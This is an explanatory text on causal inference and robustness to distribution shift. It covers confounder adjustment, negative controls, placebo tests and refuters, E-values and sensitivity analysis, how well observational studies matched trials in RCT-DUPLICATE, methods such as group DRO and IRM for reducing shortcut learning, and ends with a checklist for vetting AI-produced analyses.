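Adjusting for a variable blocks any path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider already blocks its path, and adjusting for it or for one of its effects removes the block. Severity meets both conditions here. There is no need to adjust for the doctor's habits, because they affect the risk of death only through treatment.

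The first condition excludes controls recorded after the treatment, such as severity a week later. Controlling for some earlier variables can also bias the estimate. Suppose that people who live alone are more likely to come by ambulance and to get the drug, while frail people are more likely to come by ambulance and to die. Arrival by ambulance is then a collider on the path treatment ← living alone → ambulance ← frailty → death. Adjusting for it would introduce a bias, so it is a mistake to control for everything on the admission form.

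The language model that Sawarni and colleagues tested left out necessary controls in 42 of 174 questions and included harmful ones in 10. In 24 questions from one study of home visits to young children, it treated observational data as if it came from a randomised trial and used no controls, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment".

Data can contradict a causal graph but cannot prove that it is right. According to the hospital's graph, a doctor's habits should not predict death among patients with the same severity and treatment. If they do, the graph is missing an arrow or a confounder.

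An analyst should also check whether the groups are comparable on the chosen controls. Chou and colleagues require the groups' averages to differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations after any reweighting, and each case's estimated probability of treatment to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The hospital's groups differ in severity by 1.5 standard deviations before adjustment and by zero afterwards, and the treatment probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. In a test on 231 simulated datasets, a language model used such diagnostics to rate 192 of oci-agent's estimates satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates had smaller errors and better-calibrated intervals. However, these diagnostics cover only recorded variables.

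### Negative controls

A negative-control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but that has the same confounders as the real outcome. The analyst repeats the analysis with this outcome and should find no effect.

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity but did record pressure sores, which the drug neither causes nor prevents. If 12% of severe cases and 2% of mild ones develop sores, then 10% of treated patients and 4% of untreated patients will have them. An analyst who sees the drug appear to cause sores has good reason to distrust its apparent effect on deaths.

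The test needs an outcome that is related to severity but that the drug does not affect. Hay fever might be equally common in severe and mild cases, so a test using it would find nothing even though severity still confounds the result for deaths. Pressure sores would also be a poor choice if the drug made patients sicker, because it could then cause sores by keeping them in bed.

A negative-control exposure replaces the supposed cause instead. Researchers studying whether smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight can repeat the analysis with the father's smoking. If the association is about as strong as it was for the mother's smoking, the family's circumstances are a more likely explanation than her smoking. The control is imperfect because the father's smoke may reach the mother.

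RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using insurance records, shows how informative such tests are. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports that 83% of the project's 35 control outcomes, which included negative controls and outcomes with a known effect, came out as expected. The results below are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events happen in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference.

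| Imitated trial | Pneumonia (expected ratio about 1) | Main outcome in the records | Main outcome in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRITON (drugs against blood clots) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.90) |
| IMPACT (treatments for chronic lung disease) | 1.09 (0.90 to 1.32) | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) |

The imitation of TRITON failed the negative control test but agreed with the trial on the main outcome. The imitation of IMPACT passed but found a significant harm where the trial had found a significant benefit. The imitations of POET-COPD and PARADIGM-HF also passed but missed benefits that the trials had found.

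A study can also pass a test because its estimate is imprecise. One study that imitated a trial found a ratio of 0.68 for major bleeding, when it should have been about 1. It passed because its interval, 0.40 to 1.17, included 1. Another study had a ratio much closer to 1, at 0.91, but failed because its interval ended at 0.98, just below 1.

### Placebo tests and automatic refuters

A placebo date is a pretend start date for a treatment, set before the real one. For the town that lowered its speed limit, the difference-in-differences estimate was 7 fewer accidents. Suppose that in the year before the change, its accident rate had already fallen from 54 to 50, while the other town's had fallen from 49 to 48. Pretending that the limit changed a year early gives an estimate of (50 − 54) − (48 − 49) = −3. The new limit cannot have caused this, so the towns were on different trends. If those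 trends continued, the limit prevented only 4 of the 7 accidents. The test would miss the effect of a bypass that opened in the same month as the new limit.

A placebo treatment is a made-up treatment, usually assigned at random by a computer. DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, runs this test and several others automatically, and calls them refuters. AI agents can call such libraries too, so an AI-produced report may come with a list of passed refuters. The raw comparison at the hospital, which leaves out severity and is wrong by 16.5 percentage points, would pass all three of these:

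| Refuter | What the program does | Result that counts as a pass | Result for the raw comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment | Replaces the treatment with a random one | About zero | About zero |
| Random common cause | Adds a random variable to the controls | No real change | Still about 9 extra deaths per hundred |
| Data subset | Repeats the analysis on a random part of the records | Little change | Still about 9 extra deaths per hundred |

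The random treatment has no link to severity, so testing it cannot reveal confounding by severity. Adding a random control does not adjust for severity, and a random subset contains the same mixture of patients as the whole. These refuters can catch faulty code, an estimation method that finds effects in noise, or a result that depends on a few unusual cases. A failure is a good reason to reject an analysis, but a pass is no evidence against an unrecorded confounder.

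Balance and placebo tests are aimed at confounding, but Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) point out in *Making sense of sensitivity* that passing them does not rule out confounding by variables that nobody observed.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

Unlike the m-value, sensitivity analysis allows for a confounder missing from the records. It calculates how strong that confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

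The best-known measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced for risk ratios. It uses two numbers to describe an unrecorded confounder. RR_UD is the largest ratio by which the outcome's risk differs between levels of the confounder, within either treatment group. RR_EU is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among treated than untreated cases. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, had already proved that such a confounder can inflate a risk ratio by at most

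B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1).

To find the weakest confounder that could explain away an observed ratio RR, set both numbers equal to E and B equal to RR. This gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the hospital's raw comparison, the risk ratio is 25/16, or about 1.56. The E-value is 1.56 + √(1.56 × 0.56) = 2.5. A confounder associated with treatment and with death by a risk ratio of 2.5 each could account for the whole result.

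Severity is stronger than that on both counts. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, a ratio of 4. Without treatment, they die 4 times as often as mild cases, and this rises to 6 times with treatment, so RR_UD is 6. B is then 24/9, or 2.67, and dividing 1.56 by it gives 0.59, the lowest the true ratio could be with a confounder of that strength. The actual ratio after adjustment is 17.5/25, or 0.70.

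VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For the hospital, this is 2.2. Data from a million patients with the same death rates would raise it only to just under 2.5. More data can shrink a p-value without limit, but it cannot raise this E-value above the E-value for the estimate itself.

P-values and E-values can rank findings differently. VanderWeele and Ding compare breastfeeding's association with less childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001, E-value 1.8) and its association with less ovarian cancer (p = 0.006, E-value 3.4). The leukaemia association has the stronger statistical evidence, but a weaker confounder could explain it away. However, the ovarian cancer study had not adjusted for socioeconomic status, so even with an E-value of 3.4, researchers need to argue that this confounder is too weak to explain the association.

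VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for a good E-value. A low E-value means the evidence for an effect is weak, and a drug with a small real benefit will always have a low E-value. The E-value also doesn't account for measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting.

### The dispute over E-values

Critics object that the E-value is only the observed risk ratio on another scale. It contains no information about which confounders exist, how common they are or how closely they relate to variables already in the analysis. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) therefore argue in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that it can mislead in both directions. Many weak confounders may together exceed a high E-value, and a strong confounder may add little bias if the analyst has already adjusted for something closely related to it.

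Sjölander and Greenland illustrate the problem with records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. Patients who had used certain anti-inflammatory painkillers were 1.24 times as likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. Adjusting for 14 recorded characteristics lowered this ratio to 1.15, which they treat as the true ratio for the demonstration. Leaving out all 14 therefore caused a bias of only 7%, and the E-value of the unadjusted ratio was 1.79.

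Taken together, the 14 characteristics had actual strengths of 9.93 for the link with the painkillers and 261 for the link with the diagnosis. An analyst who compared those figures with 1.79 would expect the association to be worthless, and the formula for B would allow a true ratio as low as 0.13. The figures are large because each is a maximum over every combination of the characteristics. A rare combination can have an extreme ratio but affect too few patients to cause much bias.

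In practice, researchers seem to use E-values mostly as reassurance. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers with E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that the E-values in those few overlapped with the E-values in the rest.

Cinelli and Hazlett propose a different measure for results from linear regression. They describe a confounder by the share of the remaining variation it explains in the treatment (R²_D) and in the outcome (R²_Y), after accounting for the recorded controls and, for the outcome, the treatment. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to the software for this method, give the resulting bias as

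bias = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × standard error × √df,

where df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients. The robustness value is the share that a confounder would have to explain in both treatment and outcome to bring the estimate to zero.

The hospital's raw estimate of 9 points has a standard error of 0.80 and a robustness value of 10.6%. Severity explains 36% of the variation in treatment but only 7.5% of the remaining variation in death. Because only the first share exceeds the robustness value, that value alone can't show whether severity could explain the result. The full formula shows that it could, since it gives a bias of 16.5 points, exactly the gap between the raw and adjusted estimates.

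The method's main advantage is that it lets an analyst compare a missing confounder with a recorded one. Cinelli and Hazlett apply it to a survey of refugees from Darfur, which asked whether being injured in an attack changed people's attitudes to peace. Attackers had little information about individuals but targeted women for sexual violence. A researcher might therefore argue that, within a village, nothing unrecorded was as closely related to injury as gender. The software can calculate the largest bias that a confounder as strong as gender, or two or three times as strong, could cause. Inserting gender's own shares into the bias formula instead can seriously understate that bias.

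Someone who knows about the attacks still has to make the argument about gender. If the most important confounder is unlike anything in the records, the comparison may be falsely reassuring. But it at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute, which few papers do. Cinelli and Hazlett found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four of 64 non-experimental causal papers in three leading political science journals in 2017.

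### What experiments cost and where their results apply

A randomised experiment avoids the need to guess about missing confounders, but it can be expensive. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where p₁ and p₀ are the death rates with and without treatment. With the hospital's true rates of 17.5% and 25%, this comes to about 925 patients in total. A drug that lowered deaths by only 0.75 points would need about 103,000.

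Online A/B tests are much cheaper per person, but some treatments can't be randomised. Chou and colleagues note that Netflix cannot randomise whether a member actually plays a game. It could instead randomise an invitation to play. Suppose an invitation raises the share who play from 10% to 20%, and the share who keep subscribing from 80% to 80.5%. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.05, an effect of 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to members whom the invitation persuaded to play, and it is valid only if the invitation does not affect subscriptions in any other way.

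The result of a sound experiment may also not hold in another place. The hospital's drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones, so a trial with equal numbers of each finds a reduction of 7.5 points. In a clinic where only 10% of cases are severe, the reduction would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 points. Reweighting the result this way works if the effect in each group is the same in both places and the trial recorded the characteristic that changes the effect, which here is severity.

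Trial conditions also differ from ordinary practice. Wang and Schneeweiss note that trial participants usually take their drugs more consistently. Of the 32 trials they imitated, 13 had a run-in phase before randomisation, for instance to check that patients tolerated the drug. Two trials admitted mainly patients who had responded well to one of the treatments being compared, which favoured that treatment. Similarly, an effect measured over two weeks in an A/B test may fade once the feature is no longer new.

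### RCT-DUPLICATE

When an experiment is impossible, it helps to know how often careful observational studies agree with experiments. Wang, Schneeweiss and their colleagues selected 30 completed trials and two that were still running. For each, they wrote a protocol that copied the trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as insurance records allowed, and registered it before looking at results. They then used more than 100 characteristics from before treatment to match patients who started one drug with similar patients who started the other.

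They measured agreement in several ways, including the correlation between the effects in the trials and in the records. They checked whether the two studies reached the same conclusion about statistical significance, giving partial credit when the records met a trial's goal of showing that a drug was no worse. They also checked whether the estimate from the records fell inside the trial's 95% interval, and whether the gap between the two estimates was small enough to be due to chance.

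| | Correlation | Same conclusion on significance | Estimate inside the trial's interval | Gap small enough for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 trials | 0.82 | 75% | 66% | 75% |
| 16 close imitations | 0.93 | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| 16 others | 0.53 | 56% | 50% | 69% |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that study design matters a great deal. But the researchers separated close imitations from the others after the fact, so the difference needs confirmation. The overall correlation also depends on a few trials, and removing one or two outliers moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. For the two trials that were still running, the researchers finished their analyses before the results came out, and both analyses agreed with the results on every yes-or-no measure.

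A trial and an analysis of patient records can disagree for reasons other than confounding. In IMPACT, patients had to stop their usual lung medication when the trial began, which can cause flare-ups that ordinary patients would not have had. The trial and the records analysis may therefore have measured different effects. Wang and Schneeweiss conclude that it is hard to separate the influence of such differences from that of chance and leftover confounding.

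Two diabetes trials show why the choice of comparison group matters. In the imitation of LEADER, adjustment raised the hazard ratio for heart attacks and similar events from 0.57 to 0.82, close to the trial's 0.87. In the imitation of SAVOR-TIMI, adjustment raised it from 0.65 to 0.81, with a narrow interval of 0.76 to 0.86, but the trial found no effect (1.00). The E-values of the adjusted ratios are almost the same, at about 1.7 and 1.8, so a reader could not have used them to tell which result to trust.

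SAVOR-TIMI compared its drug with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the researchers used patients on an older class of drugs as the comparison group, and did the same for two other trials, CARMELINA and TECOS. The older drugs were much cheaper, so the researchers expected the groups to differ in wealth, which the records do not capture. Someone who knew the prices could have predicted this problem before seeing any data. In all three cases, the records showed a statistically significant benefit that the trial did not find.

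The conditions favoured observational research, because the team chose trials whose important confounders appeared in the records and excluded those with too few patients. An AI agent given an arbitrary data file and a question has no assurance that its data meet these conditions, so 0.82 is probably too optimistic a guide to its accuracy.

### An order for checking an AI-produced analysis

The cheapest checks come first, and a serious failure at any step can make the later ones unnecessary.

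1. **Restate the claim as an intervention.** Name the people, the change, the alternative and the date when treatment starts. If the report does not contain enough information to do this, treat its result as a description of the data.
2. **Find out how cases came to be treated.** If the report calls the data randomised, look for the evidence. A claim that depends on randomisation fails if people or their doctors chose the treatment.
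3. **Check the date of every control.** Remove any that the treatment could have affected and rerun the analysis. If the effect disappears or reverses, the original estimate can't stand.
4. **Draw the graph with someone who knows the setting.** If an important confounder is in the records but not in the analysis, add it. If it is missing from the records, the claim remains provisional however narrow its interval.
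5. **Check balance and overlap.** If few untreated cases resemble the treated ones, the estimate either applies to a smaller group or has no sound basis.
6. **Run a negative control or a placebo date that shares the suspected confounder.** A clear effect where none is possible overturns the claim until somebody explains and removes the cause. Automatic refuters belong here too, as a check on the code.
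7. **Calculate how strong a named confounder would have to be.** If a realistic one could reverse the result, do not act on the estimate alone.
8. **Run an experiment if the decision justifies the cost.** Start with the people and the version of the treatment that the decision concerns. A precise result in the opposite direction overturns the observational claim for them, even if it passed every earlier check.

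## Training models to use causal features, and whether it helps

If a model relies on a shortcut, its developer can try to retrain it to use the intended features instead. This takes extra information, because a shortcut and an intended feature can predict the label equally well in ordinary training data. Depending on the method, the developer needs labels for the shortcut, data from several settings, or edited examples.

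### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss in whichever group the model handles worst. For a model with weights θ, training looks for

min_θ max_g E[loss(θ) | group g].

In the animal photographs, each combination of animal and background is a group. For each set of features, the table gives the lowest average loss any model reaches in the first source, and that model's loss in its worst group.

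| Features | Average loss | Loss in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Shape and background | 0.28 | 1.87 |

Ordinary training favours the bottom row and group DRO favours the top one.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three tasks with known shortcuts. For one task they built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A large network can memorise those 56, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. On celebrity faces, where gender was a shortcut for predicting hair colour, group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training (41.1%).

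The method worked much better when the researchers stopped training before the network had memorised the examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training, standard settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% (97.3%) | 86.0% (93.2%) |
| Hair colour | 41.1% (94.8%) | 88.3% (91.8%) |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.7% (82.5%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

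Stopping early was not enough by itself. With ordinary training, it lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on hair colour.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must first identify the shortcut and record it. The model does not need these labels once it is in use. The objective only covers changes in how common the listed groups are, so the model may still rely on a second shortcut that nobody listed.

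### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not require anyone to name the shortcut. The developer only has to know which environment each example came from, such as a hospital or a year. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation Φ of the input for which one classifier w is optimal in every environment e:

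min Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment.

R_e is the average loss in environment e. For the usual losses, the condition means that cases with the same representation have the same average outcome in every environment, which is close to requiring calibration in each one.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the outcome Y:

- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
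- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best predictor that uses both features gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best predictor that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both, so it meets the condition. It also stays accurate if somebody sets X₂ to a million, whereas the predictor that uses both features would be off by about 900,000.

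Minimising the loss in the worst environment would not stop the model from using X₂, because X₂ predicts Y well in both environments. Group DRO works on the photographs because some of its groups contain only cases where the shortcut fails.

The exact IRM condition is hard to optimise, so the practical version uses a penalty:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ makes the prediction itself and w rescales it. If a slight rescaling would lower the loss in one environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty rises. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

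In simulations with 20 features and three environments, IRM usually estimated the weights far more accurately than ordinary training, often by orders of magnitude. But the theoretical result for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 20 inputs and a rank of 10, that means more than 12. The environments must also differ in how the spurious features behave, so randomly splitting one dataset would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

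### Retraining the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds with the background matching the bird in 95% of images. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a network trained only on images with matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

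These results suggest that much of the problem lies in the last layer, which weights the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrain only the last layer, on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks with much less computation. The developer still needs group labels, but only for the small set.

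Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned, and simplicity bias sometimes prevents the network from learning one. In one experiment, each image combined an easy handwritten digit with a harder picture of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the researchers could not recover the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve worst-group accuracy, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

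### Editing the training examples

Counterfactual augmentation changes the data instead of the objective. People edit each text, changing only what is needed to make the opposite label correct. For example, they turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one. With both reviews in the training data, the word "horror" no longer predicts the label. The editors need to know what makes a label correct, but they don't need to know the shortcut. Every edit costs money.

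*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) compared human edits of film reviews with automatic rewrites that reversed the sentiment. BERT models trained with the human edits were 4.9 to 21.5 percentage points more accurate on Amazon reviews and 1.9 to 9.5 points more accurate on Yelp reviews.

They also tested whether the words people consider decisive carry over to other kinds of review. Using a simpler classifier, they replaced the words people had marked as reasons for the label with random ones. Accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words instead lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. On pairs of sentences, replacing the other words also lowered accuracy in new domains, but by much less than replacing the marked words did.

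Kaushik and colleagues offer a simple model of why classifiers use irrelevant words in the first place. Suppose x₁ causes y with a weight of 1, while x₂ has no effect but shares a common cause with x₁. If every source of variation has a variance of 1, a regression that sees x₁ exactly gives the two features weights of 1 and 0. If it sees x₁ with a measurement error of variance v, the weights become

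3/(3 + 2v) and v/(3 + 2v).

With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. The regression uses x₂ because it contains information about the true x₁ that the measurement missed. Editing both versions of a text breaks the link between x₂ and the label, so x₂ no longer helps.

### Replacing events with letters

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, June 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The method, CAPT, uses GPT-4o-mini to find the events in a question, such as a husband setting an alarm, and replaces them with random capital letters. Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on the rewritten questions with their reasoning and answers. New questions go through the same replacement before they reach the small model, so the full system also depends on GPT-4o-mini.

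They tested the method on CLadder and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

| Events in the test questions | PrOntoQA, ordinary | PrOntoQA, CAPT | CLadder, ordinary | CLadder, CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 99.5% | 87.5% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Implausible | 70.8% | 82.5% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Random strings | 79.0% | 81.0% | 62.7% | 69.4% |

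Gui and Ji report that CAPT lowers accuracy on familiar questions by no more than 3%. That held when they fine-tuned on 90% of the data, but with 100 examples, accuracy on familiar PrOntoQA questions fell by 12 points. With 90% of the data, CAPT still raised accuracy on implausible PrOntoQA questions from 74% to 93%. On CLadder, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as CAPT.

CAPT assumes that the names of events don't affect the answer. This is true of puzzles that state all the relevant facts and rules. In a real analysis, replacing names with letters would hide informative ones such as "severity at admission". As with most corrections to reward models, someone has to decide in advance what the model should ignore.

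### Sixteen prediction tasks

Most of these experiments used data with a known shortcut, often one the researchers had planted. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the general idea on 16 real tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into domains, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

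For each task, they sorted the features using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes prediction task, where the domains were racial groups, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set had 17 features, made up of those four and others such as obesity, which can both cause diabetes and result from its treatment. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

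Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the original and the new domains on all 16 tasks. Their accuracy also often dropped less between domains. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where the researchers could test this.

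Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and similar methods, and none of these methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, had similarly found in earlier work on images that no method of this kind systematically beat ordinary training.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that one reason such methods fail is that their guarantees assume many diverse training domains, and a developer with only a few cannot check whether the conditions hold. The extra penalty may also remove information that any good predictor would need.

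Nastl and Hardt also checked whether their result depended on how they had sorted the features. They moved single features in and out of the causal sets and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly, had subsets that did better than the full set in the new domain. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception does not support selecting causal features.

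### Why non-causal features can help in a new place

The theory behind causal prediction is about the worst case. If the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and the outcome depends on them in the same way everywhere, then the causal predictor f_c satisfies

max_Q E_Q[loss(f_c)] ≤ max_Q E_Q[loss(f)] for every predictor f.

Q ranges over all distributions that interventions on the features could produce, however strong the interventions. This does not show which predictor is better under a mild shift.

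The example with X₁ and X₂ shows how large a shift may have to be. In the first environment, the causal predictor has a mean squared error of 10 and the predictor that uses both features has an error of 0.91. Now suppose X₂ becomes noisier in a new place, so that its noise variance rises from 1 to v. The causal predictor's error stays at 10, while the other's becomes

(10 + 100v)/121.

The causal predictor is better only if v exceeds 12. When the noise variance of X₂ is five times its original value, using both features still gives an error of just 4.2, but at 100 times the error is 83. Nastl and Hardt also found in their own simulations that the causal features did best only after a strong shift.

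Sometimes there is no trade-off. For example, two states may have different shares of young people and graduates, but people with the same recorded features are equally likely to be unemployed in both. The best predictor in one state is then also the best in the other, and leaving out any useful feature makes its predictions worse.

### Imperfect causes and hidden confounders

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They say other research suggests that causal methods may help in predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital (the problem that the asthma rule raised) and in predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system.

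The causal sets were also approximations. The strict ones left out any feature that might also be an effect of the outcome, so they probably omitted real causes. Survey columns may measure causes only roughly, and other columns can then supply the missing detail, as x₂ did for x₁. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the causal features an analyst can realistically choose than about a complete and exactly measured set of causes.

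Hidden confounders are another explanation. *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, argues that the distribution of an unrecorded confounder often changes between domains. Suppose wealth affects both education and diabetes but is missing from the data. Education may then predict diabetes differently in a region with a different distribution of wealth, even though education itself affects diabetes. Adding health insurance data might improve predictions because it partly reveals wealth. The related paper *When Shift Happens* (2025) proves that under such shifts a model has to learn relationships specific to each environment as well as the stable ones.

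Their experiments give a less one-sided result than the 16 tasks. With XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with the strictly causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. With three of the four other methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, by about half a percentage point to one point. Using only the strictly causal features lowered accuracy for every method, while using the arguably causal ones lowered it little or not at all.

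Predicting accurately in a new domain is also a different goal from knowing what to change. High blood pressure can help a clinic decide whom to screen for diabetes, even if treating it would not cure the disease. Even if the model used only causes of diabetes, the clinic could not rely on its weights to decide what to change. Some causes may affect diabetes through others, as education may through obesity, and the relationships may be confounded, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge.

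### When causal selection pays

A developer moving a model to a new place often has a few labelled cases from there. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how much causal knowledge helps in this situation for linear regression. In their example, skin cancer records come from two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new population, while another may or may not. A model can safely use the causes of the disease as features, but adding the second symptom improves its predictions if that symptom looks the same in both populations.

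The developer can train one model for each candidate set on the plentiful old data and use the new cases to choose between them. Kostin and colleagues prove that this works when the best candidate beats the others by a margin in squared error of at least about

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled cases from the new place).

There must also be enough old data, and the features must not have shifted so far that errors in the old population no longer indicate errors in the new one. In favourable cases, the number of new cases needed falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable excess error. With 50 features and an ε of 0.01, that is roughly a drop from thousands of cases to dozens, ignoring constant factors.

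Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate. Large shifts tend to create large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new place differs a lot from the old one. When the margin is small, choosing the wrong candidate also does less harm.

Selecting features can also help without any distribution shift, because the model has fewer weights to estimate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) study the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting an outcome. This set, called the Markov boundary, consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the IRM example, it contains both X₁ and X₂, even though IRM tries to remove X₂.

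For a simple linear regression with n cases and p features that include the boundary, estimating the weights adds an expected error of

σ²p/(n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. With 1,000 cases and 400 features, this is 0.67σ². If only 20 of those features belong to the boundary, using just those lowers it to 0.02σ².

Wan and colleagues tested this on 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases each. Giving a model the true boundary reduced its typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression and 12% for TabPFN. The reduction was only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for LASSO, which already select features as they learn. The gains were largest when there were many features, most of them redundant. That may be another reason selection did not help on the 16 real tasks, since 14 of them had at most 218 features.

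In practice, somebody has to find the boundary first. None of the three discovery algorithms that Wan and colleagues tried could handle more than 200 features within the computing budget, and the gains were still small at that size. At 200 features, the most reliable algorithm improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4%. The algorithms tended to leave out features that belonged to the boundary, which usually does more harm than including redundant ones, because more data reduces the harm from a redundant feature but cannot replace the information in a missing one.

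### What robustness to many shifts requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, regardless of its architecture or training. This does not necessarily conflict with the results on the 16 tasks, because the theorem applies only to agents that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts (*General agents contain world models*, 2025).

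The example with X₁ and X₂ helps explain why. Suppose an agent must predict Y and knows each time which part of the system somebody has changed. If somebody sets X₂ at random, a robust agent must stop using it, because X₂ no longer reflects Y. But if somebody sets X₁ at random, the agent must keep using it, because Y still depends on it. An observer who saw only these responses could work out that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is not, so an agent that always responds correctly must have that information in some form.

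An agent with a causal model can use X₂ even though it is not a cause of Y, as long as nothing has disturbed the link between them, and ignore it otherwise. So the theorem is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models do better with all the features, and with the skin cancer example, where the best predictor includes a symptom that has not changed.

The theorem depends on the range of shifts. If the same decision were best under every shift, an agent could make it without knowing anything about causes. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that has only done well at a few new hospitals, where the shifts may have been mild. The type of task matters too. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent that only has to consider immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.
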